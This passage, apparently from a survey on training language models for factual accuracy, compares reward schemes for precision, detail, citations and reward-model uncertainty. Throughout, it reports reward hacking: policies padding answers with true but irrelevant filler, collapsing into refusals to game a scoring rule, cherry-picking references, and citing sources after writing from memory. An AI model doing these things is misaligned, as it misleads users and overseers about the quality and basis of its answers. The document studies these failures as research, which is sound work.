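| Precision and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance (μ = 0.1) | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three (λ = 0.01, μ = 0.1) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three (λ = 0.1, μ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

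Rewarding precision alone raised precision by 24.7 points, but the judge preferred the original model's answers more often than not. Adding a small reward for detail raised both precision and the number of supported claims, but the judge chose the resulting answers even less often. The policy trained with both rewards was the best of the six by the checker's measures. The researchers read its answers and found that it had added general statements that were true but less relevant to the question.

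With a heavy weight on detail, the policy made 88% more supported claims than the original model but won only 45.7% of comparisons. Language model judges usually favour longer answers, so length bias can't explain why the most detailed policies lost. The relevance term restored the win rate to 54.4% but lowered precision by 1.6 points.

Chen and colleagues chose as their main model the version trained with no explicit reward for detail, which achieved a 23% gain in supported claims. They did not have people check the results, partly because checking one long answer by hand costs about four dollars. The model that judged relevance in training was much weaker than GPT-4o, the judge in the final test, so it is less likely that the policy merely learned one judge's preferences.

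### Other ways to keep detail

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, give the policy a checklist of facts to cover. Before training, they sample eight base-model answers to each question, check the claims against Wikipedia and keep the supported ones, leaving out duplicates and unimportant facts. Suppose the checklist for the canal has three items: the year it opened, the engineer, and the voyage round Africa that it replaced. An answer that gives the right year, names the wrong engineer and doesn't mention Africa scores 1/3 for recall and 1/2 for precision.

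Since the checklist can't cover everything a policy might write, a small truthfulness model also scores every claim. It learned from the base model's supported and refuted claims, so policy training needs no searches, and computing a reward takes about 2 seconds, compared with 10.6 for FActScore. The full reward also includes a small preference score and a length penalty. The table shows how the balance between the checklist and truthfulness scores affected the results for Qwen2.5-14B. LongWiki and LongFact are sets of prompts that call for long factual answers.

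| Factual reward | LongWiki recall | LongWiki precision | LongFact win rate against base model |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.66 | 0.44 | – |
| Checklist only | 0.68 | 0.42 | 95.0% |
| Half checklist, half truthfulness | 0.68 | 0.55 | 94.6% |
| Truthfulness only | 0.37 | 0.72 | 36.8% |

Truthfulness alone produced accurate answers that covered much less. The even split improved precision without losing recall. Its win rate is very high mainly because the opponent was a base model that had not been trained to answer questions and was prompted with ten examples. On Factory, a harder set of prompts, it won 65.5% of comparisons. The checklist-only policy won 81.5% there even though its precision was lower than the base model's, so the judge preferred the fuller answers despite their errors. The method can't reward a fact that is missing from all eight of the base model's samples, except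 for any credit the truthfulness model gives.

An all-or-nothing reward gives a model a much stronger incentive to leave out detail. In *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) give a long answer a reward of 1 if every claim is supported and 0 otherwise, then subtract up to 0.2 if it contains little information. The table shows results for Qwen3-4B before and after training, and its last column is accuracy multiplied by the number of claims.

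| Test prompts | Claims per answer | Share correct | Correct claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 16.6 → 8.0 | 28.7% → 75.7% | 4.8 → 6.1 |
| LongFact | 22.6 → 14.7 | 89.9% → 97.3% | 20.3 → 14.3 |

Cutting claims clearly helped on biographies, where most of the model's claims had been wrong. On LongFact, however, the policy dropped six correct claims per answer along with about two wrong ones. The researchers also counted an outright refusal as fully correct when they scored whole answers, and the policy refused about 30% of the biography prompts, which inflates the rise in fully correct biographies from 5.0% to 44.2%.

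They tried two stronger incentives for detail. A bonus for giving more information than the original model, as judged by a language model, hardly changed the number of claims, perhaps because the judge marked down the original's long answers for their errors. A score based on the ratio of the trained model's claim count to the original's made answers longer but gave the lowest accuracy on all three long-form tests.

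Chen, Asai and colleagues use a binary retrieval-augmented reward that does not require full support. An answer earns 1 if a language model finds no contradiction with the retrieved documents, and 0 otherwise. The checker reads the whole answer at once instead of extracting claims, which makes training two to four times faster than with VeriScore. However, an invented detail about an obscure person can pass if no retrieved document covers that point.

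Adding a claim to an answer can never raise this reward. If each claim independently has a 98% chance of passing, a ten-claim answer gets a reward of 1 about 82% of the time, and a fifty-claim answer about 36% of the time. Only the penalty for drifting from the starting model discourages the policy from leaving out detail. In one set of runs with the penalty's weight, β, set to 0.001, the policy learned to write very short, uninformative answers. Raising β to 0.003 prevented this.

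With a suitable penalty, the policy made fewer claims but almost as many correct ones. On biographies, Qwen3-8B went from 30.0 claims per answer to 13.6, while correct claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6. The next table compares this policy with one trained on VeriScore.

| Qwen3-8B | Wrong claims in long answers | Length-controlled AlpacaEval win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 61.9% | 54.7% |
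| VeriScore reward | 40.6% | 42.2% |
| Binary reward | 37.5% | 53.9% |

The binary reward did only slightly better on factual errors, but it avoided the loss of quality. The VeriScore policy had drifted into vague, high-level statements, much like Meta's policy without the relevance term. The single pass over the whole answer and the pass-or-fail score seem to matter together. When the researchers rewarded the share of claims that no document contradicted, the policy went back to adding true but less relevant statements.

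Liu and Wang, whose method for attaching a confidence to each claim was described under calibration, reward correct claims only if the answer is relevant. An answer that fails an automatic relevance check scores −1. If it passes that check and similar ones for format and verifiability, each correct claim adds 0.4 and each wrong one subtracts 0.6, so an extra claim raises the expected score when it is more than 60% likely to be correct. Assuming the relevance check works, the three answers about the canal would score 0.4 (short), 15 (full) and −1 (stray), and adding more facts about Panama could not change their order.

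Liu and Wang report 90.2% accuracy on LongFact for this method and 79.4% for Meta's. But they took Meta's figure from an earlier paper, and the two groups scored the same untrained Llama model differently. Liu and Wang measured 74.5% and Meta measured 60.0%, a larger gap than the one between the methods. Comparing the methods would require using the same checker and base model for both.

In *Only Say What You Know*, Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026) retrained models with the VeriScore reward and the binary reward under the same conditions. Averaged over five sets of prompts, each reward raised the F1 of Llama-3.1-8B from 61.5 to about 68. Neither helped Qwen3-8B, which started at 65.6 and ended at 65.2 and 65.8. This is hard to reconcile with the results of Chen, Asai and colleagues on the same model, where training halved the number of claims in biographies but kept the correct ones, which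 should have raised F1 clearly. Luo and colleagues were using these rewards as baselines for their own method, so they had less reason to tune them well.

### Five methods, retrained

Amatya and colleagues had a broader aim, to reproduce five methods in their original settings and then compare them on one base model. FLAME and Meta's reward, which they call FactGRPO, were two of the five. The others were:

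- FactAlign, which labels whole answers and single sentences as desirable or undesirable and trains on these labels without forming pairs.
- KnowRL, which uses GRPO to reward correct short answers and refusals, with extra credit for supported facts in the reasoning.
- FAITH, which estimates whether the model knows an answer, writes that estimate into the prompt, and then trains with PPO.

None of the published results held up in full.

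| Method | Measure | Published | Reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLAME | Gain in biography score over standard training | 5.6 points | 2.6 points |
| FLAME | Win rate against standard training | 51.2% | 37.7% |
| FactAlign | Change in F1 after retraining | +24.8 points | −2.6 points |
| KnowRL | Accuracy on attempted SimpleQA questions | 1.9% → 4.6% | 2.0% → 5.7% |
| FactGRPO | Biography precision | 25.9% → 47.1% | 35.8% → 36.9% |
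| FAITH, without its retrieval stage | Gain in precision | 1.2 points | 0.3 points |

Some of these failures reflect missing materials more than flaws in the methods. FLAME's reward models were never released, so the researchers had to use substitutes. They retrained FactAlign without the general preference data that its developers had mixed in. The model those developers released did beat its starting model, by 2.7 points. The researchers trained FactGRPO for 400 steps, about a tenth of the published number, and updated only a small set of added weights, so their result can't refute the published gain.

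KnowRL's improvement did reappear, but it came from leaving refusals out of the accuracy calculation, and the trained model gave fewer correct answers than the original. On 500 SimpleQA questions, the original model refused 10.2% and got 9 right out of about 449 attempts, or 2.0%. The released KnowRL model refused 93.0% and got 2 right out of 35 attempts, or 5.7%.

The reward is 2 for a correct answer, 1 for a refusal and −1 for a wrong answer, so the policy maximizes its expected reward by refusing whenever its chance of being right is below two thirds. A collapse into refusal is therefore unsurprising, and four of the researchers' own training runs ended with refusals on at least 97% of questions. A run that began with the supervised stage and used the paper's settings kept refusals near 0.2%, so the collapse depends on the training setup as well as the reward.

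Amatya and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with each of the five methods and scored the results with the same judge and checker. They used two sets of short-answer prompts and two sets of long-answer prompts. Alpaca-Fact, the more varied of the long-answer sets, contains ordinary requests for factual information. The precision columns show scores before and after the researchers removed claims that a language model had labeled irrelevant.

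| Method | Claims per biography | Biography precision | Alpaca-Fact precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 27.6 | 35.1% → 28.3% | 61.8% → 49.1% |
| FLAME | 23.5 | 33.8% → 29.4% | 62.1% → 50.0% |
| FactAlign | 27.1 | 34.3% → 28.4% | 59.8% → 48.4% |
| KnowRL | 29.8 | 28.1% → 23.7% | 58.2% → 47.1% |
| FactGRPO | 25.4 | 34.2% → 30.1% | 62.4% → 47.1% |
| FAITH | 0.6 | 37.4% → 37.2% | 10.1% → 9.7% |

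Only two improvements over the untrained model were statistically significant. One was FAITH's biography precision after the filter, which is meaningless in practice because its biographies averaged three words. FAITH had learned from short quiz answers and answered every prompt in that style. The other was FactGRPO's gain of 0.017 in biography F1, also after the filter, which was no longer significant when the researchers changed K from 20 to 23. On TruthfulQA, a set of short questions about common misconceptions, FactGRPO lost about 18 points of accuracy and FAITH about 25.

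The null result is limited because Amatya and colleagues trained each method only once, on a single model of 8 billion parameters, with smaller budgets than the original papers. The last stage of training, whether reinforcement learning or preference training, changed long-form precision by less than three points from the supervised stage. This could mean that the rewards are weak or that the runs were too short. Luo and colleagues found a six-point gain on the same family of Llama models, which suggests that factuality rewards can help more under different training conditions, though their F1 scores don't filter out irrelevant claims.

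### Filler claims

Amatya and colleagues use "filler" to mean claims that the evidence supports but that don't address the prompt. Asked for a biography of the garden designer Diego Suarez, a FactGRPO policy wrote that it had no information about him, then explained that garden designers consider climate and soil, and listed some famous ones. The precision term gave this answer 0.93. Asked about Rangi Te Kanawa, the policy wrote mostly about the soprano Kiri Te Kanawa and scored 0.67.

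These examples come from a run that omitted the relevance term by mistake. The researchers retrained with the full reward and found no measurable benefit. The relevance term adds at most 0.1, so it could not have outweighed the 0.93. In the repeated run, the average reward still rose with the number of filler claims.

It is less clear that training taught the policy to write filler. Every model that answered at length included filler in roughly two fifths of its biographies. Removing irrelevant claims lowered biography precision by 6.8 points for the untrained model and 4.1 for FactGRPO. On Alpaca-Fact, it lowered precision by 12.7 points for the untrained model and 15.3 for FactGRPO. Filler does increase the reward, but 400 steps of training did not consistently produce more of it.

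For all the models that wrote at length, the filter lowered precision by 4 to 15 points. This drop probably overstates how many claims were irrelevant. In the hand-labeled sample, where the two annotators agreed with each other, they also agreed with 99% of the filter's "relevant" labels but only 55% of its "irrelevant" labels. Using the filter in a reward would therefore also penalize a policy for some claims that belong in the answer.

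## Evidence: rewarding citations and checking what they prove

Checkers that measure factual precision search for their own evidence, so an answer can score well even if it cites no sources. A citation gives the reader a specific source to check for a specific sentence.

### Four properties of a cited sentence

A sentence with a citation can have four properties: the source exists, the source supports the sentence, the model drew the sentence from the source, and the sentence is true. The third property is called citation faithfulness. Each row below shows a different failure.

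| Sentence and citation | Source exists | Supports the sentence | Sentence drawn from it | True |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The Suez Canal opened in 1869", citing an invented article | No | No | No | Yes |
| The same sentence, citing a real page about the Panama Canal | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| The same sentence, written from memory and then matched to a page with the right year | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
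| "The Suez Canal opened in 1859", copied from a page that confuses the opening with the start of digging | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

A program can check that a source exists, and a person or a language model can read it to judge whether it supports the answer. Checking whether the answer is true may require other sources. Faithfulness is harder to check. The answer in the third row looks exactly like one the model wrote after reading the page, so no one can tell them apart by comparing the answer with the source.

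### Giving judges the evidence

OpenAI's *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) was an early attempt to make answers easier to judge by putting evidence next to them. The researchers gave GPT-3 a text-only browser with commands for searching, following links and quoting from a page. The model gathered quotes, then wrote an answer from them. Labelers compared two answers to the same question, each with its own quotes, and the researchers trained a reward model on about 16,000 of these comparisons.

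Checking whether a quoted passage supports a technical claim is easier than judging the claim from scratch, which takes research and often expertise. It is also easier to write instructions for this check that different labelers will apply in the same way. The best version of WebGPT wrote 64 answers to each question and kept the one with the highest reward score. In 56% of comparisons, judges preferred these answers to ones written by people using the same browser. With the references removed, they preferred WebGPT's answers to the top-voted Reddit answers in 69% of comparisons.

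But the judges saw only the evidence the model had picked. Nakano and colleagues acknowledge that this encourages a model to "cherry-pick references" that judges will find convincing, even if they misrepresent the evidence as a whole. Easier judging also didn't guarantee that a reward model would learn to score supported answers higher. When Singhal and colleagues later trained one on the WebGPT comparisons, its scores mostly followed the length of the answer.

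In *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022) required DeepMind's GopherCite to back each answer with a word-for-word quote. They prevented invented quotes by restricting the model's output inside quotations to text from a retrieved page. Raters judged whether each of two answers was a plausible reply and whether its quote was enough to establish it, then chose the answer they preferred. They were told to mark an answer unsupported if they needed more information to be convinced or knew it was false.

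The reward model was trained on 33,242 rated pairs. Like the raters, it was given the question, the answer and the quote but not the rest of the page, so it could not check whether a quote was taken out of context. The table shows how often raters found GopherCite's answers both plausible and supported.

| Version | Short factual questions | Requests for explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trained by imitation, first answer | 50.4% | 36.4% |
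| After reinforcement learning, first answer | 60.9% | 46.3% |
| Trained by imitation, best of 64 by reward score | 80.0% | 57.9% |
| After reinforcement learning, best of 64 (short questions) or 16 (explanations) | 74.8% | 66.9% |

Choosing among many candidates helped more than reinforcement learning. For comparison, human-selected answers and evidence scored 83.5% on the short questions. Each test set had only about 120 questions, so differences of a few points mean little.

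Menick and colleagues also had the system reply "I don't know" when the reward score of its chosen answer fell below a fixed threshold. With the threshold set so that the system answered 70% of the questions, the share of its answers that were good rose from 80% to just over 90% on short questions, and from 67% to just over 80% on explanations. One threshold worked for every question even though Bradley-Terry scores for different prompts have no common zero, perhaps partly because the reward model also learned to predict whether raters would find a single answer plausible and supported.

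Declining also discarded good answers. If the system had attempted all of 100 short questions, it would have given about 80 good answers. It gave about 63 by attempting 70, so the 30 it declined would have produced about 17 good answers and 13 bad ones. Under the simple scoring rule for abstention, declining them is worthwhile only if the penalty for a bad answer is more than about 1.3 times the reward for a good one. For explanations, the declined questions would have produced about 11 good answers and 19 bad ones, so declining is worthwhile once the penalty exceeds about 0.6 times the reward.

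A "good" answer here is plausible and supported, but it can still be false. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, GopherCite was no more truthful than before, partly because a quote can support a sentence even when the page it comes from describes a fictional world. WebGPT did better than GPT-3 on the same questions, with 75% of its answers true. Nakano and colleagues attribute this to the search engine's filtering and to their instruction that labelers favour trustworthy sources, although WebGPT still sometimes quoted very unreliable ones.

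Neither system's reward measured faithfulness. GopherCite wrote its answer before choosing the quote, and Menick and colleagues state that they did not try to ensure that the quote was the reason for the answer.

### A citation reward, step by step

Newer systems write long reports with dozens of citations, too many for people to check during training. Shao, Asai and colleagues (2026), in *DR Tulu*, trained an open model with 8 billion parameters to search for sources and write such reports. The main reward comes from a list of criteria for each question, which a language model applies to the report. A smaller, separate reward covers citations:

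1. Extract the report's claims and record which retrieved snippets each one cites.
2. Compute V, the share of cited snippet labels that match a snippet the model really retrieved. V is 0 if the report has no citations.
3. Give each claim a recall score r. A judge model reads the cited snippets together and gives 1 for full support, 0.5 for partial support and 0 for none. If the claim has no citation, the judge decides whether it needs one, and r is 0 if it does and 1 if it doesn't.
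4. Give each claim a precision score p, which is 1 if the cited snippets are relevant and 0 if they are not. A claim without a citation gets 1.
5. Combine the two as f = 2rp / (r + p), or 0 if both are 0. The reward is 0.6 times the average f plus 0.4 times V.

Suppose a short report on the Suez Canal makes three claims.

| Claim | Citation | r | p | f |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The Suez Canal opened in 1869." | A snippet with the year | 1 | 1 | 1 |
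| "It shortened the voyage from London to Bombay by thousands of kilometres." | A snippet about the shorter voyage, with no distance | 0.5 | 1 | 0.67 |
| "Steamships gained most from it." | None, though the judge thinks it needs one | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The average f is 0.56. Both citations match retrieved snippets, so V is 1 and the reward is 0.6 × 0.56 + 0.4 = 0.73. The policy could raise this reward in several ways.

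| What the policy does with the third claim | Average f | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves it as it is | 0.56 | 0.73 |
| Deletes it | 0.83 | 0.90 |
| Finds and cites a snippet that fully supports it | 0.89 | 0.93 |
| Replaces it with "Canals let ships take shorter routes", uncited | 0.89 | 0.93 |

The truism gets the same reward as the properly sourced claim and requires no searching. Adding ten more like it would bring the reward to 0.98. This filler problem is worse than the one with rewards for factual precision, where a truism must at least pass a search for evidence. V is also easy to satisfy, since a report gets the full 0.4 for citing a single retrieved snippet, even an irrelevant one.

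The rest of DR Tulu's reward works against these incentives in the formula. A truism about canals is unlikely to satisfy any criterion specific to the question. A language model also writes new criteria during training to penalize bad behavior, and Shao and colleagues give the example of copying sources word for word to raise citation precision.

Reinforcement learning raised citation precision on a benchmark of scientific questions from 65.3% to 90.5%, and citation recall from 51.6% to 71.6%. It is hard to know how much of this gain came from the citation reward. Shao and colleagues switched the reward off after step 650 because it had levelled off and was slowing training, then switched it back on from step 3,350 until training ended at step 4,000 because citation performance had dropped. In a controlled comparison between steps 650 and 1,300, the model scored 86.4 on the benchmark with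 the reward and 86.7 without it, although citations account for half of that score. The model apparently kept citing well for some time without the reward before its citations began to get worse.

*DEEPRUBRIC* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) follows DR Tulu in adding a score for the citations on each claim. This score makes up a fifth of the total reward.

### Chains of evidence and gates

A report can cite a good source for every sentence and still leave a hole in its argument. Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining the Evidence*, designed a reward called CaRR for questions that take several linked searches. An example would be "In which country was the diplomat behind the canal that opened in 1869 born?" Before training, a language model splits the question into statements with blanks:

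- [Canal] opened in 1869.
- [Diplomat] led the building of [canal].
- [Diplomat] was born in [country].

The response has to name the canal and the diplomat as well as the country, and the cited pages have to support each completed statement. Each supported statement must also connect to the final answer, either directly or through other supported statements. Suppose the policy answers "France", names the Suez Canal and Ferdinand de Lesseps, and cites pages that support the first and third statements but not the second, which connects de Lesseps with the canal. The first statement, about the opening date, then has no connection to the answer, so only the third counts and the score is 1/3.

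CaRR adds this score only when the final answer is right:

reward = 0.7C + 0.3CS.

C is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and S is the attempt's chain score divided by the highest chain score in the group. If another attempt in the group completed the chain, the attempt with the broken chain gets a reward of 0.7 + 0.3 × 1/3 = 0.8, and the one with the complete chain gets 1.

This reward gives no credit for truisms, because the list of statements is fixed before training. It is also computed from at most 20 cited pages, to stop a policy from citing everything it finds. However, the judge checks each statement against all the cited pages together, so a policy is not penalized for citing the right page after the wrong sentence.

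Rewarding evidence seems to have improved the answers too. On BrowseComp, a set of very hard search questions, a 30-billion-parameter model got 20.5% right before reinforcement learning, 18.9% after training that rewarded only correct answers, and 24.8% after training with CaRR. CaRR also beat answer-only training on the other three benchmarks. Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to shortcuts. A policy rewarded only for correct answers can learn to guess from one or two of the clues, which works less well on new questions.

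*MedAgent-R1* (Chen, Zhang and Cai, 2026) reverses this dependence by rewarding an agent for a right answer to a medical question only if every claim in its explanation cites a passage that supports it. A separate model estimates the probability that each passage supports its claim, and every probability must exceed 0.7. If they all do, the policy also receives half their average. If any does not, the policy loses 0.25 and gets nothing for the answer. The two rewards compare as follows, leaving out smaller terms for retrieval.

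| Response | CaRR | MedAgent-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer, complete support | 1 | 1.5 |
| Right answer, no support | 0.7 | −0.25 |
| Wrong answer, every claim supported | 0 | 0.5 |

CaRR rewards a lucky guess more than a well-documented wrong answer. MedAgent-R1 does the reverse, which makes sense if a clinician will read the explanation before acting on it. However, this means the policy can get some reward for reporting its sources accurately even when it draws the wrong conclusion.

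Chen and colleagues compared their reward with ordinary answer-only training on the same 7-billion-parameter model. In the last column, a claim counts as fabricated if it has no citation or the cited passage doesn't support it.

| Training | Accuracy | Fabricated claims |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 69.6% | 16.5% |
| Reinforcement learning, answer only | 74.6% | 31.8% |
| Reinforcement learning, full reward | 75.1% | 4.7% |

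Answer-only training made the policy more accurate but nearly doubled its fabrication rate. The full reward kept the accuracy and removed most of the fabrication. When Chen and colleagues removed only the condition on the answer's reward and still rewarded support separately, the fabrication rate was 12.8%, so the condition accounted for much of the reduction.

The support check scores a claim by its best citation, so each extra citation is another chance to pass, and irrelevant ones don't lower the score. Chen and colleagues try to prevent padding with a small penalty that grows with the number of searches. This limits how many passages the policy has available to cite, but it doesn't penalize attaching all of them to every claim. Removing the penalty raised fabrication only from 4.7% to 5.8%, perhaps because the policy rarely padded its citations, or perhaps because the penalty did little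 to prevent it. DR Tulu's precision score may have a similar gap, since the judge assesses a claim's snippets together and a claim with one good snippet could score well despite several useless ones.

### How well judges compare answers with sources

All these rewards rely on a model that can read a passage and tell whether it supports a claim. ContextualJudgeBench, which Salesforce researchers published in 2025, tests a related skill with 2,000 pairs of answers based on supplied documents. The criteria have a fixed order. The judge should first prefer the answer that sticks to the documents, then the more complete one if both do, and then the more concise one if they are equally complete. (The benchmark calls the first criterion faithfulness, but it means support by the documents, not that the model drew its answer from the source it cited.)

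Under this order, a short answer with the supported date of 1869 ranks above a detailed account of the canal that gives the unsupported date of 1859. A weighted sum doesn't guarantee this ranking, because enough extra detail can outweigh the false date. MedAgent-R1's condition comes closer to the benchmark's order.

The best judge in the original tests, OpenAI's o1, chose correctly about 55% of the time. A choice counted as correct only if the judge picked the right answer whichever answer came first, so random guessing would score 25%. Current models are much stronger than o1, and checking a single claim against a snippet is easier than applying three criteria in sequence. Still, the result is a reason to test judges on grounded answers before using them to assign rewards, even if they do well on ordinary chat.

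### Citations added after the fact

Perfect judges of support would still miss the third row of the first table, where the model writes from memory and then finds a page that fits. Researchers call this post-rationalization. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, looked for it with a test adapted from earlier work by Wallat and colleagues:

1. The model answers a question from five retrieved passages and ends each sentence with one citation.
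2. The researchers copy four consecutive words from one sentence and paste them at the end of a passage that the sentence did not cite.
3. The model answers again with the altered passage among the five. The originally cited passage is still there, unchanged.
4. The researchers find the matching sentence in the new answer and check whether it now cites the altered passage.

In one case, the model correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about him. Khan and Bhuyan then pasted "Heath Ledger plays the" into a plot summary of a Batman television episode. The model gave the same answer but cited the episode summary instead.

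They also ran the test without the pasted words as a control. For the main version the control rate is zero, because the model sees the original passages again and repeats its original answer. The control matters more in another version, where they pasted words into a passage that the answer already cited for a different sentence. All the original answers cited that passage, so finding it cited somewhere in 79% to 90% of the new answers does not show that the pasted words attracted the citation.

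The study tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and three search agents that other groups had trained from it with verifiable rewards. All four models got the same instructions and passages. For the main version, the table shows how often the citation moved to the altered passage.

| Questions | Base model | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ | 14.0% | 12.8% | 14.1% | 14.7% |
| QAMPARI | 9.1% | 13.4% | 7.5% | 12.2% |
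| HAGRID | 14.8% | 13.8% | 13.6% | 18.6% |
| RAGTruth | 2.9% | 4.1% | 3.6% | 5.9% |

None of the agents was reliably better than the base model. The only statistically significant difference was R-Search's higher rate on RAGTruth, and it lost significance under a looser way of counting.

The agents' rewards did not depend on their citations. Search-R1 and ReSearch earned their reward when the final answer matched a reference answer, and R-Search earned some extra for steps in its search. If two attempts give the right answer, but one cites the passage it used and the other cites a random one, both get the same reward, so training does not favor the first.

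The study could detect only changes of about seven points or more, so it could have missed a modest benefit. A seven-point drop would have cut the base model's rate roughly in half on NQ and HAGRID, and was impossible on RAGTruth, where the rate started at 2.9%. The agents had also learned to run their own searches over several turns, but the test gave them fixed passages and allowed a single reply. Search-R1 declined to answer about half of the QAMPARI questions, so the comparison covers only the questions each model answered.

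The meaning of a moved citation is also debatable. After the change, the altered passage contains some of the sentence's words, so a model told to answer only from the passages might reasonably cite it. Khan and Bhuyan raise this objection themselves but did not check cases by hand. The test can also miss unfaithful citations, because a model that answers from memory and always cites the most suitable article would pass.

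This finding is compatible with the medical experiment, where answer-only training made citations much worse, because the setups differed. Chen and colleagues measured whether the cited passage supported the claim, and their policy controlled its own searches. The policy had also started from examples selected for good support, so its citation quality had further to fall. If a reward ignores citations, nothing prevents their quality from drifting, and how far it drifts can depend on the starting model and the task.

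MedAgent-R1's reward also checks support, but Chen and colleagues state that it cannot enforce faithfulness. They have indirect evidence that the policy came to rely more on the passages it retrieved. When they replaced those passages with irrelevant text, accuracy fell by 17 points for the fully trained policy and by only 5 for the answer-only policy, which must have been answering largely from memory.

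*ATTRICITE* (Choi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on a different task, identifying the right source. The researchers removed a citation from each of a set of passages from scientific papers and rewarded the model for finding the paper that the author had cited. Its accuracy rose from 49.4% to 59.8%. The model gets no reward for finding a different paper that supports the passage equally well. Success at this task also doesn't show that a model will report the sources it used for its own answers.

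Khan and Bhuyan suggest turning their test into a penalty. During training, the developer would paste a few words from the policy's answer into an uncited passage, run the policy again and lower the reward if the citation moved. This needs no judge model, but the policy has to generate a second answer. Their version would also be open to reward hacking, because the pasted words always come at the end of a passage. A policy could avoid the penalty by learning to ignore the last few words of every passage, so the developer would at least have to vary where the words are pasted.

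## The reward model's own uncertainty

Several groups estimate the uncertainty in a reward model's score and lower the reward when that uncertainty is high. This penalty mostly steers the policy away from answers that are unfamiliar to the reward model. Those answers may or may not be the unsupported ones, so the penalty does not necessarily teach the policy to write cautious answers.

### Scarce data and divided judges

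A reward model's prediction of which answer judges will choose can be uncertain because its training data included few similar comparisons, or because the judges disagree. Statisticians call the first kind of uncertainty epistemic and the second aleatoric, and more data reduces only the first.

Suppose judges choose the flat, false "1859" over the hedged "1869" 60% of the time. After ten comparisons, with six votes for "1859", the true share of judgments favoring it could plausibly lie between about 30% and 80%. After 10,000 comparisons, the share is almost certainly within one percentage point of 60%, though the judges are as divided as before.

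*Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes uncertainty caused by scarce data from uncertainty caused by disagreement among people, because a stronger judge can help with the first but is of little help with the second.

### Estimating the uncertainty

The most common way to estimate a reward model's uncertainty is to train an ensemble, a set of reward models that learn from the same comparisons with different random settings, and measure how much their scores vary. In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025) trained ten reward models with identical data and settings, which gave widely varying scores to the same answer about who created Superman.

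Some of the spread between reward models' scores can be meaningless, because Bradley-Terry scores have no fixed zero point and each model may settle on a different one. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) deals with this by adding a small training penalty that pulls the two scores in each pair toward a sum of zero. Xu and colleagues avoid the problem by training a model that scores pairs instead of single answers.

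The spread can be turned into a score interval, r ± k · u, where r is the score, u the estimated uncertainty and k a chosen width. If the intervals of two answers don't overlap, the reward model counts as confident about which is better. *RewardUQ* compares four ways of estimating u:

- an ensemble of small output heads on one frozen language model
- an ensemble of lightweight adapters that adjust every layer
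- repeated runs of one model with random parts switched off
- a single Bayesian output layer, whose uncertainty is larger for answers unlike those in the training pairs

The ETH team trained each method on three preference datasets and ranked them by a measure that credits confident correct predictions and penalizes confident wrong ones. The Bayesian layer led in most settings but fell behind the ensemble of heads on one dataset. The starting model mattered more than the method. The two methods that keep the language model frozen did much better when it had already been trained as a reward model, on about 26 million comparisons. The team did not train any policies, so the ranking doesn't show which method best prevents reward hacking.

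Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, get their intervals from a single model. Their method, UARM, learns from numerical ratings:

1. The reward model predicts quantiles of the rating an answer would get, such as the value that 10% of ratings would fall below, then 20%, and so on. The median serves as the score.
2. The quantiles divide the scale into bands. For each answer in a held-out set, the researchers count how many neighbouring bands they need to cover the true rating, always using the narrowest run of that many bands.
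3. They pick the number of bands that covers 90% of the held-out ratings and use it for every new answer.

The last two steps are a form of conformal calibration, which guarantees at least 90% coverage on average, provided the new answers come from the same source as the held-out ones. Policy training changes the answers, so the guarantee weakens once the policy starts exploring. The quantiles measure how much ratings vary among answers that the model represents similarly, so a wide interval may reflect disagreement among raters, and an unfamiliar answer won't necessarily get a wide interval.

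Pan and colleagues tested UARM on the half of the test answers with the lowest estimated uncertainty. They measured how much of the variation in those answers' ratings the scores explained (R², where 1 is perfect).

| Ratings | Random half, no uncertainty estimate | Ensemble | Best earlier method | UARM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer, helpfulness | 0.357 | 0.395 | 0.527 | 0.543 |
| UltraFeedback, overall quality | 0.563 | 0.632 | 0.770 | 0.794 |
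| PKU-SafeRLHF, severity of harm | 0.850 | 0.881 | 0.955 | 0.985 |

UARM came first on all three datasets, usually by a small margin. Pan and colleagues claim in their abstract that UARM reduces reward hacking, but they report no policy training, which they leave to future work.

### How a penalty reverses a ranking

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) tests three ways of combining an ensemble's scores: the mean, the lowest score, and the mean minus a multiple λ of the variance. A similar rule, the lower bound, subtracts a multiple of the standard deviation instead.

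Suppose five reward models score two answers about when the Suez Canal opened. One answer gives 1869, with a hedge. The other gives 1859 followed by invented archive numbers, which the first reward model happens to overrate.

| | Hedged "1869" | "1859" with archive numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Five scores | 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 | 4, 0, 1, 1, 0.5 |
| Mean | 1.00 | 1.30 |
| Lowest score | 0.80 | 0 |
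| Mean − 0.5 × variance | 0.99 | 0.32 |
| Mean − 1 standard deviation | 0.86 | −0.10 |

The false answer has the higher mean because one model's error outweighs the other four scores. The other three rules reverse the ranking. A variance penalty reverses a ranking when λ times the difference in variance exceeds the lead in the mean. Here, that product is 0.5 × 1.94 = 0.97, and the lead is 0.3.

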